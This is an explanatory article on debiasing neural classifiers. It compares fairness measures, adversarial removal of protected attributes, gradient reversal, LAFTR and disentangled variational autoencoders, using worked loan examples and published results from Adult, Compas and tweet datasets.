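# Removing bias inside a neural classifier: adversarial training, disentangled representations and fairness constraints compared

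## What a biased classifier is and how its bias is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. It may mark a loan as likely or unlikely to be repaid, or a chest X-ray as showing disease or not. A neural classifier learns to do this from examples with known answers, and it picks up any pattern that helps, including unwelcome ones. If most of the good borrowers in a bank's records are men, a network may treat signs that an applicant is male as evidence of creditworthiness and score women lower.

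Researchers call a classifier biased when it relies on a variable it should not use, known as the bias attribute. In laboratory tests this may be something harmless, such as the colour of a handwritten digit. When it is a personal characteristic covered by discrimination law or policy, such as race, sex or age, it is usually called a protected attribute. Three families of methods try to prevent this reliance by changing how the network trains. Comparing them requires some agreement on what the network computes and on what counts as bias, and agreement on what counts as bias has been surprisingly hard to reach.

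### The network and plain training

Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*, describe a deep classifier as two parts in a row. An encoder f takes the input x, which may be the pixels of an image or the columns of an application form, and turns it into a representation z = f(x), a vector of numbers. A second part h, which many papers call the head, turns z into a prediction. The two parts learn together. Plain training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts both so as to make the average error on the n training examples as small as possible:

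minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ( h(f(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

Here yᵢ is the true label of example i, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The bias attribute doesn't appear in the formula, so training favors using it whenever that lowers the loss, which it often does. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the most accurate classifier possible predicts a positive outcome whenever the probability of one, given the input, exceeds one half. Anything in the input that shifts this probability is therefore worth encoding, including traces of a person's sex or race. Plain training is the baseline for nearly every debiasing method.

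### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Removing the protected attribute from a classifier's inputs may not remove its bias, because other features can predict the attribute. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls these redundant encodings and rejects "fairness through unawareness" because of them. In lending, such features may include ZIP codes, surnames or occupations, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) by Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart. Each feature may be only weakly predictive. *Classification* gives the example of visiting the website Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. Many such visits in a browsing history can together predict a person's gender fairly well. A classifier trained without the attribute can then infer it from the other features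 and compute essentially the same function as before.

How much the remaining inputs reveal about the protected attribute varies by dataset. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the protected attribute from all the other inputs. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a set of US census records widely used in this field to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. It was 0.98 for ethnicity in a dataset on violent crime rates, 0.998 for sex in the NIH collection of chest X-rays, and 0.69 for race in Compas, a set of records on criminal defendants.

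Ceccon and colleagues then showed how biased labels affect a classifier that never receives the attribute. They relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in Adult's training data as low earners and left the test data alone. The share of true high earners that the classifier found was 0.08 higher among men than among women before the change and 0.21 higher afterwards. When they relabelled every high-earning woman, the gap reached 0.55. On Compas, where the other inputs predict race less well, relabelling all the favourable cases among Black defendants barely changed the gap (0.17 before, 0.15 after). The classifier could not tell the groups apart well enough to confine the damage to one of them, so white defendants' results fell too. Deleting the attribute is therefore a weak remedy where the other inputs are strong proxies for it, but removing the most revealing of those inputs did soften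 the effect of the bad labels.

That remedy also discards useful information. In Sharma's example, the length of a person's credit history reveals age but also helps to predict repayment, so a lender who drops it loses both. Images have no such column to drop. Judy Gichoya and colleagues found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that deep networks can accurately predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which was generally thought impossible for human experts. They could not identify which features of the images made this possible.

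### Three measures and a loan example

Most of the literature measures bias by comparing rates between groups. Write Y for the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay), Ŷ for the model's decision (1 if it approves) and G for the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires that those who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, which means equal true-positive rates:

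P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds a condition for those who would default, namely equal false-positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A 600 would repay, and in group B 300 would, so the base rates (the shares whose true label is positive) are 0.60 and 0.30. The model approves 540 of the applicants who would repay in group A and 240 of those in group B. It also approves 20 applicants who would default in group A and 35 in group B.

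| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 560 of 1,000 = 0.56 | 275 of 1,000 = 0.275 | 0.285 |
| True-positive rate | 540 of 600 = 0.90 | 240 of 300 = 0.80 | 0.10 |
| False-positive rate | 20 of 400 = 0.05 | 35 of 700 = 0.05 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 920 of 1,000 = 92.0% | 905 of 1,000 = 90.5% | 1.5 points |

The model classifies 1,825 of the 2,000 applicants correctly, or 91.25%. It misses demographic parity by a wide margin and equal opportunity by a smaller one. It meets one of the two conditions of equalized odds, since the groups' false-positive rates match. Accuracy alone would show hardly any difference between the groups.

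The measures can also move in opposite directions. If the lender had a perfect model, one that approves exactly those who will repay, the true-positive gap would vanish and equalized odds would hold, but the approval gap would grow from 0.285 to 0.30, the difference in base rates. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity because it rules out the ideal predictor whenever the groups' outcomes differ, and because it can hold while the lender chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. To raise group B's approval rate to 0.56, this lender would have to make 285 more loans there. Only 60 applicants in group B who would repay are still without a loan, so at least 225 of the new loans would go to people who default. Those defaults would make group B look like a worse risk than before, a danger that *Classification* illustrates with a company that hires diligently from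 one group and carelessly from another.

Equalized odds also has two weaknesses. It assumes the recorded outcomes are correct, so if prejudice shaped the labels, as in the relabelled Adult data, equal error rates on those labels mean little. Demographic parity does not use the labels, which is one reason people still choose it for hiring and credit. Also, where base rates differ, even the most accurate classifier will generally have unequal error rates, so equalizing them makes some group's results worse than they could have been. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan answer that unequal error rates at least show whom the mistakes harm, and that reporting them gives the lender a motive to collect better data.

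All three measures are also limited because they depend only on counts like those in the table, as Hardt and colleagues pointed out. Two models could produce identical counts in different ways, one using income and the other postcode, and any measure of this kind would have the same value for both.

### Where the three families intervene

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the bias attribute from the representation, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. Disentanglement splits the representation into parts that carry separate factors, so that the part holding the attribute can be dropped. Fairness constraints limit a measured gap between groups, such as the 0.10 above, during training. Closely related penalties add the gap to the loss.

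Wan and colleagues call constraints and penalties explicit methods because they include the fairness measure in the training objective. Adversarial training and disentanglement are implicit methods because they work on the representation, and whether the classifier then scores well on a given fairness measure depends on the task.

All of these methods act during training, while two simpler strategies act before or after it. The first changes the data, for instance by collecting or reweighting examples until the groups are in balance. The second, which Hardt and colleagues recommended, adjusts the trained model's outputs. If the loan model produces a score, the lender can set a lower cut-off for group B so that more of its good borrowers pass. Equalized odds may also require deciding some cases at random. Adjusting outputs requires no retraining, but the lender must know each applicant's group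 when making a decision. This is awkward in lending because Sharma describes disparate treatment, one of the two kinds of discrimination that US law recognises, roughly as using demographic information to issue decisions. A method that acts during training can use the group attribute to train the model, which can then make decisions without it.

### Three goals that papers pursue

Papers on these methods report results that seem to contradict each other, partly because they have different goals. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) sorts the literature by goal. Some papers aim for group parity, meaning equal rates of the kind defined above. Others aim for the best possible performance for each group on test data that resemble the training data. A third group assumes that the training data are biased and aims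 for good performance on data without that bias.

In the loan example, the lender could close the true-positive gap in a way that lowers accuracy or in a way that raises it. It could turn away 60 of the good borrowers in group A whom it now approves. Both groups would then have a true-positive rate of 0.80 and equalized odds would hold exactly, but nobody in group B would be better off and overall accuracy would drop from 91.25% to 88.25%. Critics call this levelling down. In medicine it would mean missing more disease in one group to match the other, which is probably unacceptable. The lender could instead approve 30 more of the good borrowers in group B without approving any more defaulters, which would bring both true-positive rates to 0.90 and raise accuracy to 92.75%. But that takes a model that predicts better for group B, and requiring equal rates does not by itself produce one.

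The other two goals conflict for a different reason. Suppose that postcode reveals group, and that in the lender's records group B repays half as often as group A. If the records are accurate, postcode helps predict whether new applicants from the same population will repay, and a model that ignores it will tend to make more mistakes. Now suppose that the records are wrong because clerks logged many of group B's repayments as late. When the same two models are tested against what people actually paid, the one that ignores postcode does better. The results differ because the training data no longer match the test data, a mismatch called distribution shift.

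Jones and colleagues define data as unbiased when the features that reveal the attribute add nothing to the prediction once the features caused by the true outcome are known. By their account, methods that remove the attribute from the representation were first used to enforce demographic parity, and researchers later applied them to the two performance goals with mixed results. They also prove that, when the test data resemble the training data, these methods cannot remove information from the representation without reducing performance. They take no position on which goal is right. That seems right, because the choice depends on facts about the field. For example, a disease may really be more common in one group, and it is then appropriate for a model to use that difference.

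### Uneven performance and reliance on the attribute

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 415 papers in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* and found that they use the word "bias" for two distinct problems. One is uneven performance, as when a face recognition system makes more errors on women than on men. The other is reliance on an attribute, as when a credit model's decisions depend on sex. The review classes equal opportunity and equalized odds as measures of uneven performance, and demographic parity as a measure of reliance.

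Authors regularly confuse reliance with unequal error rates. Some papers that aim to reduce reliance cite unequal error rates in face recognition as their motive, and others do the reverse. Terms such as "gender bias" and "dataset bias" are used for either problem, and several papers on reliance evaluate their methods with differences in true-positive rates, which measure unequal error rates.

Li and colleagues built two small artificial datasets to show that each problem can occur alone. In the first, 1% of the training examples came from the minority group, which needed a different cut-off on the useful feature. The classifier learned the majority's cut-off and ignored group membership. It predicted a positive outcome for 33.3% of each group, but its accuracy was 100% in the majority and 65.33% in the minority. In the second, label and group went together in 99% of the training examples.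 On balanced test data, accuracy was almost identical for the two groups, at 85.98% and 85.97%, but the classifier predicted a positive outcome for 35.9% of one group and 64.6% of the other.

The separation is convincing, but the review's formal definition of reliance is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word, because it counts any difference in prediction rates between groups. By that definition, the perfect loan model is the most biased, with a gap of 0.30, even if it uses only ability to repay. A gap in approvals is evidence that a model may be using the attribute, but concluding more than that requires checking the base rates.

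The causes of bias are less settled than its definitions. Balancing the training data does not always remove uneven performance, although the usual explanation is that one group has too few examples. When Li and colleagues balanced the Adult training data by both sex and income, accuracy was still 85.15% for women and 78.38% for men. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the disadvantaged group from the training data altogether, the true-positive gap did not significantly widen in six of eight comparisons. They found that wrong labels did far more harm than removing the group.

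The review also counted how much each paper assumes about the attribute:

| What the method knows | Uneven performance | Reliance on the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute known, and labelled in the data | 253 | 246 |
| Attribute known but not labelled | none | 8 |
| Attribute unknown | none | 30 |

Another 25 papers were surveys, and the entries add up to more than 415 because some papers address both problems. Almost all of this research assumes that the sex, race or other attribute of every person in the training data has been recorded. The eight papers in the middle row assume that the kind of attribute is known, and build a component to suit it. Methods for an unknown attribute mostly look for and give more weight to bias-conflicting examples, which are the few training cases that break the usual link between label and attribute.

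## Adversarial removal of the attribute: the method and its first tests

Adversarial training, like most of the methods that Li and colleagues counted, needs a record of each training example's attribute. The adversary uses that record to learn to predict the attribute, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail without making the label harder to predict.

### The objective and one training step

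Write a for the adversary and gᵢ for the attribute of example i. Most versions of the method add one term to the objective of plain training:

min over f and h, max over a: (1/n) Σ [ ℓ( h(f(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) − λ ℓ( a(f(xᵢ)), gᵢ ) ]

The first term is the task loss and the second is the adversary's loss. Because of the minus sign, maximising over a minimises the adversary's loss. The encoder f minimises the whole expression, which favours a low task loss and a high adversary's loss. The weight λ sets the balance between them, and λ = 0 gives plain training.

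In practice nobody solves either half of this problem outright. Training goes in small steps, each on a batch of perhaps 64 examples. The encoder turns the batch into representations, the head predicts the labels and the adversary predicts the attributes. The program then computes the gradient of each loss, which shows how the loss would change with each parameter. It moves the adversary's parameters in the direction that lowers the adversary's loss, and the head's parameters in the direction that lowers the task loss. The encoder's parameters θ affect both losses, so their update combines the two gradients with opposite signs (μ is the step size):

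θ ← θ − μ ( ∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ )

Suppose one number in z is high for most men and low for most women. If it barely helps predict repayment, the adversary's term dominates and the encoder gradually removes the difference. If it also predicts repayment well, the task loss favors keeping the difference while the adversary's term favors removing it, so the result depends on λ. Only the task loss keeps the encoder from giving everybody the same representation, which would hide sex from any adversary but be useless for predicting repayment. After training, the developer discards the adversary and uses the encoder and head like any other classifier.

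### Gradient reversal and its first use for fairness

Standard deep-learning software lowers a single loss by gradient descent. If a programmer attached the adversary to the encoder and added the two losses, the encoder would learn to make the attribute easier to predict. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this problem in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass, and on the backward pass it multiplies the adversary's gradients by −λ before they reach the encoder. An ordinary training loop then carries out the update above.

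The layer was first used to adapt classifiers to new domains, not to make them fair. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) wanted a classifier trained on labelled data from one domain, such as film reviews, to work on unlabelled data from another, such as book reviews. Their adversary predicts which domain an example comes from. They relied on an earlier theorem that bounds the error in the new domain by a sum of terms, chiefly the error in the old domain and a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart. In a small demonstration, the old domain was two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, and the new one was similar crescents rotated by 35 degrees. A plain network misclassified some of the rotated points, while the adversarially trained network classified every point in both domains correctly.

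In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) replaced the two domains used by Ganin and colleagues with two groups of people. They alternated between updating the adversary and updating the other networks, and aimed for demographic parity. They compared their method with an earlier one by Zemel and colleagues, which sorts people into clusters that reveal little about their group. They ran each method with 100 random settings on each of five splits of the data, and scored the models by accuracy minus t times the gap in positive predictions between the groups, with t ranging from 0 to 3. On the Adult census data, with sex as the attribute, the adversarial method did better at every t, and the difference was statistically significant at most values. The second test used about 100,000 US hospital records to predict readmission, with whether the patient was white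 as the attribute. There, the adversarial method's advantage was significant up to a t of about 2.

That was enough to show that the idea worked, but picking the best of 100 settings hides how often a single run goes wrong. Edwards and Storkey also remarked on the unstable dynamic between the networks. Gradient reversal is still in use. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies it to reduce gender information in a model that scores job candidates.

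### The projected update and the Adult income test

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, attached the adversary to the model's output instead of its representation. They also changed the update, because subtracting the adversary's gradient doesn't guarantee that a step will raise the adversary's loss. Write p for the gradient of the task loss and q for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the parameters of the main model. The model moves against the direction

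p − proj_q(p) − αq

The middle term is the projection of p onto q, the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. When the two gradients point in similar directions, following this part would lower the adversary's loss, so the formula removes it. The last term raises the adversary's loss, with α as its weight.

With p = (3, 1), q = (1, 0) and α = 1, subtracting αq from p gives (2, 1). A small step against (2, 1) still lowers the adversary's loss, because the task gradient outweighs the correction. The projection of p onto q is (3, 0), so the projected update is (3, 1) − (3, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The table lists the approximate change in each loss per unit of step size and includes a case with a smaller α.

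| Update | Direction | Change in adversary's loss | Change in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple subtraction, α = 1 | (2, 1) | −2 | −7 |
| Projected, α = 1 | (−1, 1) | +1 | +2 |
| Projected, α = 0.2 | (−0.2, 1) | +0.2 | −0.4 |

With α = 1, the projected update raises the adversary's loss, but it also raises the task loss. In this example, the adversary's loss rises and the task loss falls only if α is below one third. Simple subtraction with a weight of 4 would also have given (−1, 1). In general, the projection is equivalent to choosing a new weight for the adversary at every step, according to how far the two gradients overlap.

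The main model's inputs may include the protected attribute itself. In an artificial example, Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the attribute r and a second input u that was correlated with r. Without an adversary, both inputs got a weight of about 0.7. With an adversary, u got 0.6 and r got −0.6, so the model used r to cancel the information about r in u. Using the attribute this way is awkward in lending, as is adjusting a trained model's outputs by group.

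Their main test used the Adult dataset and aimed for equalized odds. They reported the error rates below, and the accuracy figures for each sex follow from their published counts.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| False-positive rate | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.070 |
| False-negative rate | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.435 |

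Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences between the sexes were not statistically significant, so the method succeeded by the measure Zhang and colleagues had chosen. But much of the reduction in those differences came from additional errors. The model correctly identified 327 of the 590 high-earning women in the test data, up from 325, and 222 fewer high-earning men than before. It also wrongly marked 313 women as high earners, up from 120. If a positive prediction brings a benefit, those extra errors favour women, but they don't help the high-earning women the model still missed.

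Zhang and colleagues proved that the model satisfies the chosen measure if both networks converge and the adversary is as good as it can be, but they acknowledged that the proof assumes a shape of loss function that neural networks don't have. Guarantees of this kind are still common. For example, *FairITR* (2026), on fair rules for assigning treatments, proves that its adversary makes decisions independent of the attribute at the global optimum. In the Adult test, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm at first got stuck in solutions closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They avoided this by raising α with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the step size.

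The Adult result is now mostly of historical interest. The main model was a logistic regression without hidden layers, so it had no learned representation to remove bias from. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reran adversarial debiasing on Adult and reported 81.6% accuracy and a gap in positive predictions between the sexes of 16.3 points, with a standard deviation of 7.5.

### Matching the adversary to a fairness measure

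Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, moved the adversary back to the representation. They had in mind a company that sells representations of its data to buyers whose purposes it can't foresee. A buyer may not care about fairness, or may even want to discriminate. Their method, LAFTR, trains on a sum of three terms:

α × task loss + β × reconstruction error + γ × adversary's score

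The adversary is trained to raise its score, while the other networks are trained to lower the total loss. The reconstruction error measures how poorly a decoder rebuilds the original input from z and the attribute. Without this term, the adversary would remove everything irrelevant to the original label from z, and a buyer who wants to predict something else would find z of little use. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, z does not need to contain it.

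Madras and colleagues designed the score to match a fairness measure. For demographic parity, the score is the share of one group that the adversary identifies correctly, plus the same share for the other group, minus 1. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect identification.

The loan model from the previous section, which approves 56% of group A and 27.5% of group B, shows why this works. An adversary that answers "group A" for every approved applicant and "group B" for every rejected one would be right about 56% of group A and 72.5% of group B. Its score would be 0.56 + 0.725 − 1 = 0.285, which is exactly the approval gap. The best possible adversary scores at least as much, so its score is an upper limit on the approval gap of any classifier that someone later builds on the representation, even one built to discriminate. The limit holds only for the best possible adversary, and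 a real one may score lower.

Madras and colleagues change the fairness target by also giving the adversary the true label. The adversary can then apply the same strategy separately to applicants who would repay and those who would default. The loan model approves 90% of group A's good borrowers and 80% of group B's, so the adversary scores 0.90 + 0.20 − 1 = 0.10 on them. The model approves 5% of defaulters in each group, so the adversary scores 0.05 + 0.95 − 1 = 0 on those. The total of 0.10 is the sum of the gaps in error rates between the groups, so the adversary now enforces equalized odds. Training it only on the good borrowers enforces equal opportunity.

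The perfect loan model approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. An adversary given only these decisions scores 0.30, so training would push the model away from perfection. If the adversary is also given the true label, whether each applicant would repay, the decisions add no information about group, and training does not change the model. Training against the first adversary aims for marginal invariance, meaning that the representation z has the same distribution in every group. Training against the second aims for class-conditional invariance, which requires the same distribution across groups only among cases with the same true label.

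How the adversary receives the label may matter too. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) tested this on tweets, using dialect as a stand-in for the author's race. An adversary without the label left a gap in true-positive rates of about 7.1 points. Adding the label to the adversary's inputs reduced the gap to 6.3, and giving the adversary extra layers for each class reduced it to 4.8. These differences are small compared with the first adversary's standard deviation of 4 points between runs.

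Averaging the score within each group matters when one group is small. In an example from Madras and colleagues, the representation is a single bit, equal to 1 for 40% of a small minority and about 3% of the majority. Even among people with a 1, most belong to the majority, so an adversary with the usual cross-entropy loss, which averages over everybody, predicts "majority" every time. Its predictions show no difference between the groups, whereas the group-averaged score is 0.37. The example slightly overstates the problem, because the cross-entropy adversary's probabilities still differ between the two values of the bit, and training uses those probabilities.

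On Adult, each version of the score tended to give the best accuracy for its own fairness measure when the gap was small. Elsewhere the results were uneven, which Madras and colleagues attributed to unstable training.

Their transfer tests were more original. They used insurance records of over 60,000 patients, with age (above or below 70) as the attribute, and trained the encoder with the equalized-odds adversary and the reconstruction term. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its representation to predict ten new labels, each recording whether a patient had filed a claim for a certain condition. LAFTR was the fairest of five methods on seven of the ten tasks. Averaged over the results they list, the sum of its error-rate gaps was 0.16, against 0.26 for a plain network trained directly on each task. That is a bigger drop than the roughly 20% their text reports.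 LAFTR lost only slightly more accuracy than the other transfer methods.

Zhang and colleagues' method, in which the adversary receives only the model's output, did hardly better than the plain network, averaging 0.25. This is good evidence for applying the adversary to the representation when others will reuse it. However, the evidence comes from one dataset, and a newly trained network could still predict age from LAFTR's representation slightly more accurately than always guessing the larger group would.

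### Why training can be unstable

In plain training the loss function stays fixed and each small step can reduce it, but in adversarial training each network's step changes the loss function the other faces. Suppose the encoder is a single number w, the adversary is a single number u, and the encoder lowers the product wu while the adversary raises it. The solution is w = u = 0. Starting from w = 1 and u = 0 with a step size of 0.1, simultaneous updates lead to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). Every step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1.01, so the pair circles the solution and slowly drifts away from it, even though each network moves in the right direction for its own goal.

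Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, found the same tendency in gradient reversal. They showed that, near a solution, gradient descent is stable only if the step size stays below a limit, which is lower when the networks circle each other more strongly. To reduce the instability, they take a trial step, compute the gradients again there, and move by the average of the old and new gradients. In the example with w and u, this cuts the growth in squared distance from 1% per step to 0.0025%. When a network that had learned from computer-rendered images had to classify real ones, the method raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. Each step takes up to twice as long. The analysis assumes that training starts near a solution, which is hard to check, and the experiments tested domain adaptation, not fairness.

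A mismatch in strength between the two networks also causes trouble. Edwards and Storkey observed that the encoder gets only weak gradients from an adversary that is too good and uninformative ones from an adversary that is too poor. With cross-entropy loss, an adversary that assigns 99% probability to the right answer produces an error signal one fiftieth the size of an undecided adversary's. A weak or lagging adversary is more misleading, because its failure can look like successful removal when the encoder may only have moved the attribute into a form that this adversary can't yet detect. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a stronger adversary may still find what a weaker one missed.

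There is no settled way to keep the adversary and the encoder in balance. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy exceeded 90% and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives the adversary a learning rate five times the encoder's. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021), Han, Baldwin and Cohn instead gave their adversaries a tenth of the main model's rate.

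The weight on the adversary is just as hard to set in advance. In a recommender system, *When Popularity Fails* (2026) got its best results with a weight of 0.001, and training became unstable at 0.1. Han and colleagues settled on 0.8 for their tweet classifier, and the bias began to grow again above about 16. These values depend on the scale of the losses, so each new application needs its own search. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) instead adjusts the weight after every pass through the data, in proportion to the fairness gap it measures, but this rule has settings of its own.

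### Several diverse adversaries

Several adversaries might detect information that a single one misses. Earlier researchers had tried ensembles of adversaries that differed only in their random starting values. Han and colleagues argued that such adversaries tend to learn the same thing, so they added a penalty that is large when two adversaries compute similar internal features. The penalty pushes the adversaries to detect the attribute in different ways, and the encoder is trained to prevent all of them from detecting it.

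They tested the method on predicting whether a tweet was happy or sad. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in African American English were happy and 80% of those in Standard American English were sad, while the test data were balanced. A pretrained network turned each tweet into a vector, and they trained only the layers above it. The table gives averages over ten runs, with standard deviations.

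| | Accuracy (%) | Gap in true-positive rate (points) | Gap in true-negative rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 71.6 ± 0.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 48.4 ± 0.3 |
| One adversary | 74.3 ± 0.4 | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 28.6 ± 3.6 |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 31.8 ± 3.2 |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5 ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 24.7 ± 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the first adversary. Adding two more ordinary adversaries made almost no difference, which supports the argument that they learn the same thing. The diversity penalty narrowed both gaps further and roughly halved the variation in the true-positive gap between runs. Accuracy also rose, but only because the link between dialect and mood was present in the training data and absent from the test data, so a model that ignored it was bound to do better on the test. Even with diverse adversaries, a gap of almost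 25 points remained in the true-negative rate, and a simple probe could still recover the dialect from the representation in about 85% of cases.

The gain in stability also depends on how much accuracy the developer will give up for fairness. In 2022, Han and colleagues ran the same task again and chose the fairest model within a permitted loss of accuracy. When they allowed a loss of up to 5%, diverse adversaries gave an accuracy of 71.9% with a standard deviation of 0.5 over five runs, against 68.1% and 10.1 for a single adversary. When they allowed 10%, the figures for diverse adversaries were 64.1% and 12.9, making them as unstable as a single adversary.

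## Separating the attribute from the rest of the representation: the methods and their first tests

An encoder trained against an adversary has to remove all information about the attribute from the representation. Disentanglement is less demanding because it lets the encoder keep that information, but only in a known part of the representation.

Work on disentangled representations follows two rather different approaches. The first, like adversarial training, needs a label for the attribute on every training example, and uses these labels to give the attribute its own part of the representation. The second works without attribute labels, using how easily a network learns each example to infer which ones follow the bias, and then reweights or recombines the training data.

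### The variational autoencoder and a fair version of it

Much of the work with labelled attributes builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress data and rebuild them. For each number in the representation, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance instead of a single value. The program draws z at random from the resulting distribution, q(z|x), and a decoder tries to reconstruct the input x from z. Training maximises

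E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds x well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q(z|x) is from a fixed reference distribution p(z), usually an independent bell curve for each number in z. An encoder that ignored x could bring this term to zero, so the term penalizes any information that z carries about x.

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) uses the autoencoder's penalty on information stored in z to discourage storing the bias attribute there. Its decoder receives the attribute directly, alongside z, as the decoder in LAFTR (Madras and colleagues) later did. If the decoder already receives the information that light falls on a face from the left, storing it in z as well increases the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

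The idea runs into trouble when the attribute is correlated with the label. The encoder may then discard information about the label along with the attribute, so Louizos and colleagues also trained z to predict the label. But a z that predicts the label well tends to reveal the attribute again. They therefore added a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy:

‖ average of ψ(z) in group 0 − average of ψ(z) in group 1 ‖²

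The function ψ turns z into a list of features. If ψ(z) were z itself, the penalty would compare only the groups' averages. With a rich enough ψ and unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if z has the same distribution in both groups, which is marginal invariance. The penalty is a fixed formula, so there is no second network to keep in balance with the first.

On the Adult data, with age as the attribute, the clustering method of Zemel and colleagues beat the fair autoencoder on the usual measures, with the highest accuracy and the smallest gap in positive predictions. But a random forest, a standard non-linear classifier, could still recover age from the clustering method's representation, and the autoencoder was better at removing it. A test on 147,473 patient records was less informative, because only 15% of the patients went to hospital and every classifier seemed to predict that nobody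 would.

The clearest success came from photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. A classifier predicted the lighting with 96% accuracy from the original images but about 50% from the representation, while accuracy at identifying the person rose from 78% to about 85%. This is an easier case than predicting income without using age, because lighting is irrelevant to identity. Much of the information about lighting still remained in the representation, since random guessing among five directions would be right only 20% of the time.

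Louizos and colleagues also compared their method with the domain-adversarial training of Ganin and colleagues on product reviews. Louizos's method was more accurate in 9 of 12 transfers between product types, and the two methods were nearly equal in the other three.

### One dimension for each attribute

The fair autoencoder removes an attribute that the developer must choose before training. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, wanted to postpone that choice. Their method, FFVAE, learns a representation with two parts. One part, b, has a single number bⱼ for each labelled attribute aⱼ, and the other, z, holds everything else. Training maximises

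E[ log p(x|z,b) ] + α E[ log p(a|b) ] − γ KL( q(z,b) ‖ q(z) ∏ q(bⱼ) ) − KL( q(z,b|x) ‖ p(z,b) )

The first term rewards reconstruction of the input from both parts together. The second rewards accurate prediction of each attribute from its own bⱼ. This needs no extra network, because a fixed function converts bⱼ into a probability. For example, a high value of b_sex might mean "probably male". The third term measures the dependence among z and the bⱼ, and is zero when they are all independent. The last is the VAE's usual comparison with a reference distribution. The weight α sets how strongly training favours predicting the attributes, and γ sets how strongly it favours independence.

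The independence term has no simple formula, so Creager and colleagues estimated it with an adversary. They took a batch of representations and shuffled each part separately, so that one vector might combine z from one image with b_sex from a second and b_age from a third. Shuffling keeps each part's distribution the same but breaks any link between the parts. A classifier then learns to tell real vectors from shuffled ones, and if a strong classifier does no better than chance, the parts are independent. FFVAE therefore brings back some of the difficulties of adversarial training. This version did not scale well to photographs of faces, so Creager and colleagues replaced the classifier there with a statistical estimate known to be biased.

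Once the encoder is trained, a user who wants a classifier that ignores sex deletes b_sex, or replaces it with random noise, and trains a small classifier on the rest of the representation. To protect a combination such as older women, the user deletes both b_sex and b_age. The encoder doesn't need retraining, and it doesn't require anyone's attributes once it is in use.

Correlated attributes are a problem for this design. If most of the older borrowers in a dataset are men, b_sex and b_age can't be independent of each other if each predicts its attribute perfectly. If the label is correlated with sex, a z that is independent of b_sex has to lose some information about the label. Creager and colleagues acknowledged that earlier work on disentanglement offered little guidance for correlated attributes.

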